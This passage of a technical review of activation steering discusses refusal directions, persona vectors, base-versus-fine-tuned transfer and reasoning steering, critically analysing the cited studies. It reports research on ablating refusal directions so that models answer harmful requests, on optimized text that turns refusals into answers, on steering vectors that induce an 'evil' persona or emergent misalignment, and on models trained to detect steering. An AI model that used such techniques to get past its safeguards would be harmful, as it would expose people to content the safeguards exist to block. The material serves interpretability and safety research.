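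Some of this uniformity is a ceiling effect, because directions of different strength look alike once nearly every answer is a refusal. There were also exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had almost no effect and left refusal at 50% of harmful and 47% of harmless prompts. The choice of direction also affected the kind of refusal. Directions from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, and those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

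Ablation produced different results. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing. They also tested a single direction computed from prompts pooled from all 11 categories.

| Model | Least effective of the 11 | Most effective of the 11 | Pooled direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
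| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues also write that ablating their main safety direction made safety refusals collapse. But in the same set of results, ablating it changed only 1.8–14.1% of refusals. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different prompts.

A simple calculation shows how directions can act alike under addition but differ under ablation. Suppose each direction *u* combines a core *c* that all of them share with a part *w* of its own, and that these parts are perpendicular to the core and to each other:

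u = s·c + √(1 − s²)·w

Two such directions have a cosine similarity of *s*². If that is 0.5, then *s* is about 0.71, and adding α*u* moves an activation 0.71α along the core whichever direction the experimenter picks. If an activation lies *k* units along the core, ablating one direction reduces this to (1 − *s*²)*k*, or half of *k*. If that is still enough to trigger refusal, the model refuses. Averaging 11 of these directions largely cancels their separate parts, so ablating the average leaves only about 8% of *k*.

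Joad and colleagues found signs of such a core using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A small set of these directions was active across all kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one style or subject. Steering with the ten directions most associated with a category reproduced the general increase in refusal, while steering with ten random directions had a much weaker and less regular effect.

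The pooled direction, which works best under ablation, is still a single direction. It works because averaging over varied examples removes most of what is specific to each category. The choice of prompts therefore determines whether an extracted direction captures a whole behavior or only one variety of it.

### Trained refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. The objective favored vectors that caused refusal when added and prevented it when ablated, and it penalized any change that ablation made to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

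This last condition exposed a flaw in the extracted direction. Ablating it lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Ablating the trained direction instead gave a score of 67.9, and across the models tested, the trained directions did about 40% less damage on average. The extracted direction evidently includes something besides refusal, as expected, since it is an average over prompts that differ in many ways.

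Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring that any combination of them with non-negative weights also control refusal. They call the set of such combinations a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although performance fell as dimensions were added, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

Any direction close enough to a working one should also work, so it is not surprising that infinitely many do. Finding perpendicular directions that work is a stronger result, but adding them to activations would not by itself show that they use separate mechanisms. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with a single core direction, so a large enough push along any of them would also move the activation far along the core direction. Ablation is a better test because removing one of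 the five would leave 80% of the movement along the core direction. If that direction alone controlled refusal, ablating one of the five should often fail to suppress refusal, but in the cones it often succeeded.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the extracted one and found that ablating either reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating one direction must leave the alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further as more of them were ablated together, and ablating four reduced it more than ablating the extracted direction did.

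Because these directions are trained, they could rely on dormant pathways. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that, when appended to a harmful request, reduced the alignment of the model's activations with one of the directions. The text they found changed refusals to answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Ordinary tokens can therefore shift activations along the direction, though the optimized text is unlike typical input. All the directions were also trained on the same target answers, which the researchers had generated using the extracted direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

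"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction controls it. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough, and described their paper as an existence proof. The later experiments are evidence that other directions control refusal too.

A direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only one that is. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces 3 of each. Removing either signal stops the refusal, and adding 6 to either one makes the model refuse a harmless request. Each signal passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, yet neither is the whole mechanism. The definition of latent behavior requires only that some vector works, but explaining how the model refuses also requires knowing whether other directions contribute.

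### Persona vectors

Researchers have applied the same approach to personality. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated it so that the experimenter supplies only a trait's name and a short description. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reuses it and adds details of the filtering.

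1. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of instructions. For sycophancy, one instruction tells the model under study to flatter the user and agree with everything, and the other tells it not to.
2. The model under study answers a set of questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 questions and five versions of the instruction, which gives 100 answers for each side.
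3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The experimenters discard answers that are incoherent or don't behave as instructed.
4. For each remaining answer, they average the activations over all its tokens at a given layer. The persona vector is the difference in means between answers with the trait and answers without it.
5. They repeat this at other layers and keep the layer where steering works best.

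Adding the vector at each step of generation then produces the trait without the instruction. In Lambert's description of a vector for "evil", the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Sycophancy likewise grows from mild agreement to absurd flattery as the strength increases.

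The procedure requires a prompt under which the model already shows the trait, so it is open to the circularity objection discussed earlier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues state that the vector is undefined without answers that show the trait. But the model doesn't have to show it often. In their experiments, models that rarely followed the instruction sometimes yielded vectors that steered as strongly as those from models that usually did. They tested the vectors on 20 neutral questions that they had not used for extraction, so steering extended the traits to prompts that don't ask for them.

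One of Chen and colleagues' results is evidence that a persona vector represents more than what cruel or flattering text looks like, which is a concern because the procedure averages over the tokens of the answers. According to Lambert, the coordinate along the vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. The model has not yet written any cruel text at that point, although the prompt itself may contain clues.

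Chen and colleagues also connected the vectors to fine-tuning, which can change a model's personality in general even when the training task is narrow. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that persona vectors explain why training on insecure computer code has led models to behave as though they had an evil persona in unrelated conversations. They describe the vectors as directions along which a model selects the character that fits its context, so training that moves activations along one of them changes the character in every context.

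Lambert describes two uses that fit this explanation. Developers can compare the activations a training example produces with those of the original model and flag examples that differ along a persona vector. These examples are likely to cause an unwanted change, even if text filters miss them. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise teach, so the weights need to change less to produce it. If the method works for that reason, fine-tuning without the vector would have used a direction that existed before fine-tuning began. That is better evidence for a latent trait than steering alone, because the vector's effect on training doesn't depend on pushing the finished model into an unusual state.

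Lambert reports work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of them, the measured trait rose almost linearly with the strength of the vector. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.84. Adding vectors can also combine traits, but not always equally. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised the model's extraversion by 1.13 points but its openness by only 0.20.

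Lambert also covers work by Lu and colleagues, who extracted vectors for more than 275 roles, from engineer to trickster. These vectors differed most along a direction that reflects how closely a role resembles the model's default assistant. During a conversation with a simulated user in distress, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end of this direction without any steering. The model's state therefore changes along this direction during ordinary conversation, which a successful steering experiment alone does not show.

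As with refusal, more than one direction can affect the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests whether vectors extracted for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, also reduce sycophancy. The best had 68% of the effect of a dedicated sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, despite low cosine similarity with it. The paper cautions that the vectors may still work through the same mechanism, because low similarity shows only that they point in different directions.

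### Which behaviors steer well

Most steering studies examine a handful of behaviors, often ones likely to respond to steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, following the method of Chen and colleagues. They extracted a vector for each behavior at layer 15 from 200 examples and tested it on 1,000 prompts, using GPT-4.1 to score how well the answers showed the behavior. For comparison, they also told the same model to show each behavior.

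| Type of behavior | Score with steering | Score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked much better for some formatting rules than others. It could make the model use double spaces, but it often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capital letters.

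Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust dispositions but has trouble injecting knowledge or a complex identity that isn't already active. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the same model imitated public figures well when prompted to. Steering's failure to bring out an ability the model had is direct evidence that the definition misses some latent behaviors, at least when the experimenter uses an extracted direction at a single layer. One possible reason is that imitating Marie Curie requires different facts in different answers, and a constant push towards the average of those answers may not help the model retrieve the right facts.

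The ranking of the other categories is less certain. When a separate experiment in the same paper varied the strength of the vectors, stock characters and formatting rules reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower and declined sooner. Bas and Novak do not explain the discrepancy. Public figures came last in both experiments.

As the steering coefficient rose from 1 to 20, the typical behavior consistently followed an inverted U, becoming more pronounced, peaking at a low or moderate strength and then declining. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. The decline in the behavior makes sense, since incoherent text can't express much of a personality. Feng and colleagues found nearly linear responses, which is compatible with this pattern if they tested only the rising part of the curve.

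Steered answers were much lower in quality than prompted ones. Over all trials, they averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers, and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages may include steering strengths that no one would choose in practice. Still, a high trait score is poor evidence of a latent behavior if the answer no longer addresses the question. For example, steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but a judge may also count rambling, irrelevant text as hallucination.

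Bas and Novak also tested whether they could predict which behaviors steer well. They expected a larger difference between the positive and negative examples to give a better vector, but its correlation with steering success was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. More training examples helped, because vectors from larger datasets could be applied at higher strengths before the text deteriorated.

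### Inputs on which steering backfires

All these scores are averages over many prompts, and an average can conceal opposite effects. For a small shift αv, the change in a model's tendency to show a behavior on input *x* is approximately

α·(v·g(x))

where *g(x)* is the gradient, the direction in which that tendency rises fastest on that input. The vector is fixed, but *g(x)* changes with the input, so the product can be positive for one prompt and negative for another. If steering raises a score by 3 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 1.

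*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors pushed behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. It also reports that, in its own experiments on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, the standard vector pointed the wrong way at most layers for three of the four tasks. A difference between averages guarantees that the two sets of examples differ along that direction, but later layers may not respond to a push along it in the expected way.

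Azizi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a few directions in which the model's output is extremely sensitive to small changes. They estimated that the effect of steering curves 50 to 3,727 times as sharply in the most curved direction as in the least. Only 1–5% of a standard steering vector's squared length lies in the 15 most curved directions. Steering with that part alone moved 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing that part from the vector improved the generated text in all 25 settings they tested.

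The lower end of that range is close to what chance would give. By their definition, an input also counts as reversed whenever the unwanted word ends up more probable than the wanted one, which could happen if the model already preferred the unwanted word. The improvement in generated text is stronger evidence because it compares the complete vector with the cleaned one.

Braun studied what predicts reliable steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the resulting vector.

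This second finding and Bas and Novak's can both be true, because Bas and Novak considered only the difference between the groups' averages, while Braun also took the spread into account. Groups with close averages can still be cleanly separated if their spread is small. For example, two groups whose averages differ by 4 hardly overlap if each has a spread of 1, but overlap a lot if each has a spread of 4.

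Braun argues that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. In another experiment, he used seven styles of prompt to extract vectors for the same behavior. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and when one did poorly on a dataset, the others tended to do poorly too. This suggests that the reliability of steering depends more on how the model represents the behavior than on the choice of prompts.

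A positive average effect on held-out prompts shows that a vector contains information about the behavior and that the model's later layers can use it, but not what will happen on a particular prompt. The definition of latent behavior depends on the share of prompts on which the steered model shows the behavior, which can't be calculated from a change in the average score. Studies would have to report results for each prompt, including how often steering made them worse.

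Even an average effect is informative only if an arbitrary disturbance wouldn't produce it too. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) tested this for refusal. Its method rotates activations within a plane that contains the refusal direction, rather than adding a vector, and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. As the activations were rotated through a full circle in 10-degree steps, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters went from refusing to complying and back, with the weakest effect in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating within a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six.

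This makes it unlikely that just any rotation would disrupt refusal. The control is less strict than it looks, however, because a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. The activations of Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 entries, and the part in a random plane would typically be only about 2.4% as long as the whole activation. Even rotating that part by 180 degrees shifts the activation by less than 5% of its length. The refusal plane presumably contains more of the activation, since harmful and harmless prompts are separated along the refusal direction. Rotating by the same angle therefore probably changes the activation more in the refusal plane than in a random one. The random vectors that Turner and colleagues used are a stricter comparison because they have the same length as the steering vector.

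## Directions moved between a base model and its fine-tuned version

In the refusal and persona experiments, researchers computed each direction in a chat model and applied it in the same model, so the results can't show whether the direction came from pretraining or post-training. To find out, researchers compute a direction in the base model and apply it in the fine-tuned version, or the other way round.

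A direction can work in both a base model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. There is no reason to expect two models trained separately from scratch to represent the same concept with the same direction.

### The four combinations

The vector can come from the base model or the tuned one, and the experimenter can add it to either.

| Vector computed in | Vector added to | What it means if the behavior appears |
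|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | The base model has the direction and can turn it into the behavior |
| Base | Tuned | The direction existed before fine-tuning, and the tuned model responds to it |
| Tuned | Base | The base model can turn the direction into the behavior, but fine-tuning may have created the direction |
| Tuned | Tuned | The vector works, but this says nothing about the base model |

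Only the two tests on the base model are direct evidence about whether a behavior is latent in it, because the definition depends on what a vector makes that particular model do.

Failures are harder to interpret, because when a vector derived from the base model fails in the tuned model, fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents the behavior, or the vector may have been a poor one all along. The second explanation is more likely if the vector also has little effect in the base model.

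Base models rarely produce text that shows the behavior, so experimenters usually generate it with the fine-tuned model and then run the base model on it. Any two differing sets of texts will give some difference in mean activations, so a vector derived from the base model is weak evidence until someone adds it to a model and tests the effect.

### Backtracking in a reasoning model

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often abandon one line of thought and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested where this backtracking comes from. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

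The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran these traces through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. To get a vector for each model, they averaged the activations at tokens shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the full traces. Tokens 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking worked best, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Neither model has processed the word "Wait" by then, so the vector can't just encode that word.

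The base-derived vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that both models share a representation. However, some similarity is expected because both vectors come from the same text, and fine-tuning may have changed the first ten layers very little.

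Several controls support the claim that the effect depends on this particular direction. In the reasoning model, the base-derived vector had a much larger effect on backtracking than random noise, the average activation, a scaled-up copy of the activation, or vectors extracted from two other kinds of reasoning step. Noise had some effect, and anecdotally the text stayed coherent, so part of the reasoning model's backtracking may be a general response to disturbance. Ward and colleagues also multiplied the vector by the matrix that converts activations into word scores, and found that it did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well.

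The direction alone does not determine when the model backtracks, though. It was active throughout ordinary reasoning text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack when it was present. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the model combines.

Their measure of backtracking is also crude, since it only counts how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm". When they checked the sentences containing these words, about 83% were real backtracking. Precision against GPT-4o's labels was lower, and fell from 63% to 48% as steering got stronger. The measure is least reliable in the base model, where it matters most, because that model might reconsider a step in other words.

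### A signal without a response

If the result holds, Llama 3.1 8B had a direction that could trigger backtracking in its fine-tuned version but not in itself. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its value h₁ records the input but has a weight of 0 in the output. Suppose fine-tuning changes that weight to 1. Adding 3 to h₁ then raises the output by 3, whereas the same addition has no effect on the output of the original network. An experimenter could find this direction in the original network's activations, even though it affects the output only after fine-tuning.

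"Already in the model" is ambiguous here, because the base model had the signal but not the response to it. The steering definition is based on the response, so on this evidence backtracking doesn't count as latent in the base model. That seems right for an evaluator who wants to know what steering could make the base model do. But it doesn't follow that backtracking would take a lot of training to add, because connecting an existing signal may take much less training than building both the signal and the response.

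Ward and colleagues suggest that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities that fine-tuning extracts, but their experiment supports the weaker claim that base models have a latent representation. However, the definition requires only that some vector works, and they tried two in the base model. A trained vector, or one extracted at other layers, might still succeed.

Some evidence from another family of models suggests that an ordinary prompt could bring out the behavior. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5 1.5B reflected on its own work, using words such as "reconsider", in 0.6% of its answers to competition mathematics problems. They then gave it reasoning written by its fine-tuned counterpart, cut off just before a "wait". With this prompt, the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the tuned model.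 However, the prompt contained the tuned model's reasoning up to the point where that model had reflected.

Zhu and colleagues also computed a reflection vector by comparing activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kinds of token elsewhere. They multiplied each activation's coordinate along the vector by a fixed factor instead of adding a constant amount. This strengthens the signal where the model already has it. They did this at several layers in the base models. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the same problems, the MATH-500 benchmark, rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers became about twice as long. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, because forcing the model to continue by appending "wait" tripled the length but raised the score only to 46.0%.

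This base-to-base steering works, but Zhu and colleagues measured a different outcome from Ward and colleagues. They evaluated the steered models by accuracy and length, not by how often the models reflected. The vector may have made Qwen's reasoning more careful without making it backtrack. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's score fell slightly, from 16.2% to 14.8%.

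### Letting the reasoning model choose when to steer

Backtracking helps only at the right moment, so it is odd to steer a model towards it constantly. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separate the steps of reasoning from the decision about when to take them, and test whether a base model can already carry out the steps if something else decides when.

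They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next word at points where the two models disagree. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength. The combined system then writes an answer as follows:

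1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system keeps that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category.
3. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token.

They compared nine pairs of models. In four, reinforcement learning alone had turned the base model into a reasoning model (the Open-Reasoner-Zero, or ORZ, models). In four others, the base model had learned to imitate reasoning text from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The last had both kinds of training. The share of gain is the part of the reasoning model's improvement that the steered base model reproduces. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

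| Base model | Reasoning model | Base score | Steered score | Reasoning model's score | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ORZ 1.5B (reinforcement learning) | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ORZ 32B (reinforcement learning) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1-Distill 32B (distillation) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 8B (distillation) | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |

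Across three mathematics benchmarks, the share of gain averaged 76% for the reinforcement-learning pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled pairs, but the individual results for those four pairs average 8.5%. The average is 11% if the pair with both kinds of training is included.

Ward and colleagues studied the pair in the last row of the table. Steering recovered almost nothing for that pair, even with trained vectors and the reasoning model determining when to apply them. This makes it less likely that Ward and colleagues just picked a bad vector or counted the wrong words. The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest, because the evidence that base models know how to reason comes from the reinforcement-learning pairs.

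Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could instead reflect a failure to find good vectors. The vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's words, which is presumably easier when those words are close to what the base model would have written.

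### How much of the skill is in the classifier?

The case for latent skills depended on using the same vector for every problem, so that anything specific to one problem had to come from the frozen model. Here the vectors are also fixed, but a reasoning model that can solve the problem determines at each token whether to apply them. If the base model would write a wrong digit and the reasoning model would write the right one, the disagreement triggers steering at that digit.

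Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse to pass on answers, because the system steers only about 5–12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. A rough calculation suggests that sparsity alone doesn't prevent it. In a 500-token solution with 40 steered tokens, choosing among 15 categories each time conveys up to 156 bits, and the choice of positions up to about 200 more, while a three-digit answer takes about 10. These are upper limits, and nobody trained the categories to encode answers, but the interventions have enough capacity to provide a lot of help.

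Ablations on the ORZ 1.5B and 32B pairs show which parts of the system matter. The full system achieved about 77% of the gain on two of the benchmarks.

- With random vectors of the same length, the share fell to −28% and −13%, so steering made the base model worse.
- With the trained vectors but a random category each time, it was 20–28%.
- With steering at random positions, it was −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

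The vectors therefore contribute to the gain, and the base model must respond to them usefully. But most of the gain comes from choosing the right category at the right time, and none of these ablations removes the reasoning model from the system. A better test would replace it with a classifier that uses only the base model's activations. If the classifier worked nearly as well, the base model would need only a little learned timing. Failure would mean that much of the apparent effect of timing came from information in the reasoning model about how to solve the problem.

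These experiments support the claim that the base models can produce useful reasoning steps when a capable model selects which kind to produce next. They don't show that reasoning is latent in the base models by the stricter single-vector definition.

### Refusal before post-training

Some base models refuse harmful requests so often without steering that refusal is hardly latent in them, even though it seems like a clear example of a behavior that developers add after pretraining. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B with prompts that labeled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. These base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

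Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen and Gemma raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and also caused refusals of harmless ones. Ablating the direction almost eliminated refusal. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism already present in the base models.

One objection is that these models may not be "base" in the usual sense, because their pretraining data could include conversations with ChatGPT. Commenters pointed out that the developers of Qwen2 and Gemma 2 describe using synthetic or filtered data. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though bluntly, and ablation did not stop the refusals. Steering it with its own refusal vector often made it claim not to understand the request. Kissane and colleagues later tested Pythia 12B, whose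 training data is public, and found a refusal rate of 13%. Some refusal therefore seems to come from ordinary text, while chat-like refusals may depend on newer training data.

Moving the direction from the base model to the chat model gives a different result. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ablating each direction on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones.

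| Model | Direction from | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Chat | None | 98% | 0% |
| Chat | Base | 95% | 8% |
| Chat | Chat | 1% | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They report similar results for Gemma 2 9B, where ablating the base direction reduced the chat model's refusals only from 98% to 87%. They also count Qwen 1.5 0.5B as a failure. But ablating the base direction in that model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as ablating the chat model's own direction, which cut them to 4%.

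Both papers' results could be true even if the models represent refusal in the same way. A base model refuses inconsistently, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect subject matter and only slightly reflect refusal. Suppose the base-derived direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a refusal direction that both models share. Ablating it leaves 91% of the activation's coordinate along the shared direction, so the chat model still refuses. The chat-derived direction could have a similarity of 0.9 and work well in both models. The weak effect of ablation in the Llama base model itself, from 21% to 17%, fits this explanation. Du and colleagues also found that the same base direction made a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B refuse 85% of harmless requests, so its failure in one chat model does not generalize to all post-trained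 models.

In their experiments on truthfulness, they extracted a direction from true and false statements and used it to flip the model's judgment of new ones. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, with effects that differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. The base model's direction also worked in the base model itself. Judging simple statements is therefore a much better candidate than refusal for a behavior that post-training leaves in place.

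### Vectors from misaligned models

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a vector to a model's activations could produce the broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning the model on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests, averaged the change in activations at each layer, and added three times that average to the original at two to four layers. Most of the original models were chat models rather than base models, so the experiment tests what one further round of fine-tuning added.

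Steering raised the share of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer from Qwen3.5 27B from 0% to 23% on one benchmark and 35% on another. The fine-tuned model reached 20% and 29%. In all six models tested, steering produced a higher share than fine-tuning. As a control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and extracted a vector in the same way. Steering with that vector produced no harmful answers.

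The experiment shows that the original model's later layers can turn the added vector into harmful answers. It can't show that the original already had the direction, because the vector came from the fine-tuned model. The harmful answers are less surprising given that both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and ablating the refusal direction had already shown that chat models can answer those. The vector might mainly suppress refusal. Open-ended questions that don't ask for anything harmful would better test whether it transfers a broader change of character.

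The average shift does not fully explain the fine-tuned model's behavior either. When Cao and colleagues steered layers 0–15 of Qwen at the shift's natural size, only 0.3% of answers were harmful, compared with 37% at two and a half times that size. Fine-tuning on secure code also made the model somewhat harmful, at rates of 10% and 15%, but the vector from that fine-tuning transferred none of the harm. That harm must depend on changes that vary between inputs or that the average over coding prompts misses.

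### Detecting steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned chat models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. Before training, the models reported at most 8% of the added vectors. Afterwards, the best model reported 95.5%, including vectors for concepts it had not seen in training.

To see what had changed, they added vectors at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the resulting shift at layer 41, the last layer. A single linear formula predicted the direction of this shift fairly well both before and after fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.83 on new concepts. They then added the shifts predicted for the original and fine-tuned models directly at layer 41 of the fine-tuned model. Only the shift predicted for the fine-tuned model triggered a report.

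Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that fine-tuning redirected a computation that already existed. The evidence that it already existed is weak, because any model that carries a disturbance forward roughly linearly would pass the first test, even if it could not detect anything. The failed transfer is also less informative than it would be at an earlier layer. By the last layer, an activation nearly determines the next word, and for the concept "anger" the fine-tuned model's shift strongly favored "Yes" over "No". The original model had not learned to answer "Yes", so its shift would be unlikely to produce that answer even if an earlier layer responded to the added vector.

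## Steering vectors trained to match fine-tuning

Venhoff and colleagues used a reasoning model to decide when to steer base models towards reasoning. A simpler method is to add fixed vectors to every token. Researchers train these vectors on the same problems and with the same reward as a fine-tuned model, then compare the scores. Steering often comes close to fine-tuning. The implications for latent skills depend on what the fine-tuning taught, which was sometimes little more than how to present an answer.

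### Training on mathematics problems

Sinii and colleagues made this comparison in four models, using GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They trained each model separately by full fine-tuning, with a rank-4 LoRA, and with one steering vector at the end of every layer. All three methods used the same reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several solutions to each problem. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if it had the correct answer inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command for a framed answer, and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models, each trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

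| Model | Problems | Base | Steering | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Steering's share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.76 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 27.39 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.51 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 52.39 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 | 94% |
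| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.51 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 44.48 | 116% |

In the fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the share was about 88% on both sets. Sinii and colleagues suggest that steering sometimes beats full fine-tuning because training so few parameters prevents overfitting. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the fully tuned models may not have reached their best scores.

Vectors trained on GSM8K carried over well to MATH. They scored at most 3.5 points below vectors trained on MATH, and in Llama 3.1 8B they scored slightly higher. The vectors therefore can't mainly be supplying methods for competition mathematics. They could be supplying a general habit of working carefully, or just the required answer format.

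### How much of the gain is answer format?

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B start near zero, but the same base models scored 32.3% and 39.1% on MATH-500 without steering in the experiments of Venhoff and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the reward, which is zero when a base model solves a problem but doesn't put the answer in a box.

Measured from those higher starting points, Qwen2.5 1.5B's gain from steering is about 12 points instead of 50, for a final score of 51.39%. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 22.05% with steering and 27.39% with full fine-tuning, both below its score without training in the other study. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different prompts and grading. Still, a 92% share of the gain means little if most of that gain is a formatting habit that one worked example in the prompt might also have produced.

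The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are more informative, because that model already answered 66% of GSM8K problems correctly in the required form. Steering raised its score by 21 points, as much as full fine-tuning did. Some of the answers marked wrong before steering may still have been correct and only lacked the required box. Sinii and colleagues could have checked this by grading the base models' answers wherever they appeared in the text.

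### One word at the start of the answer

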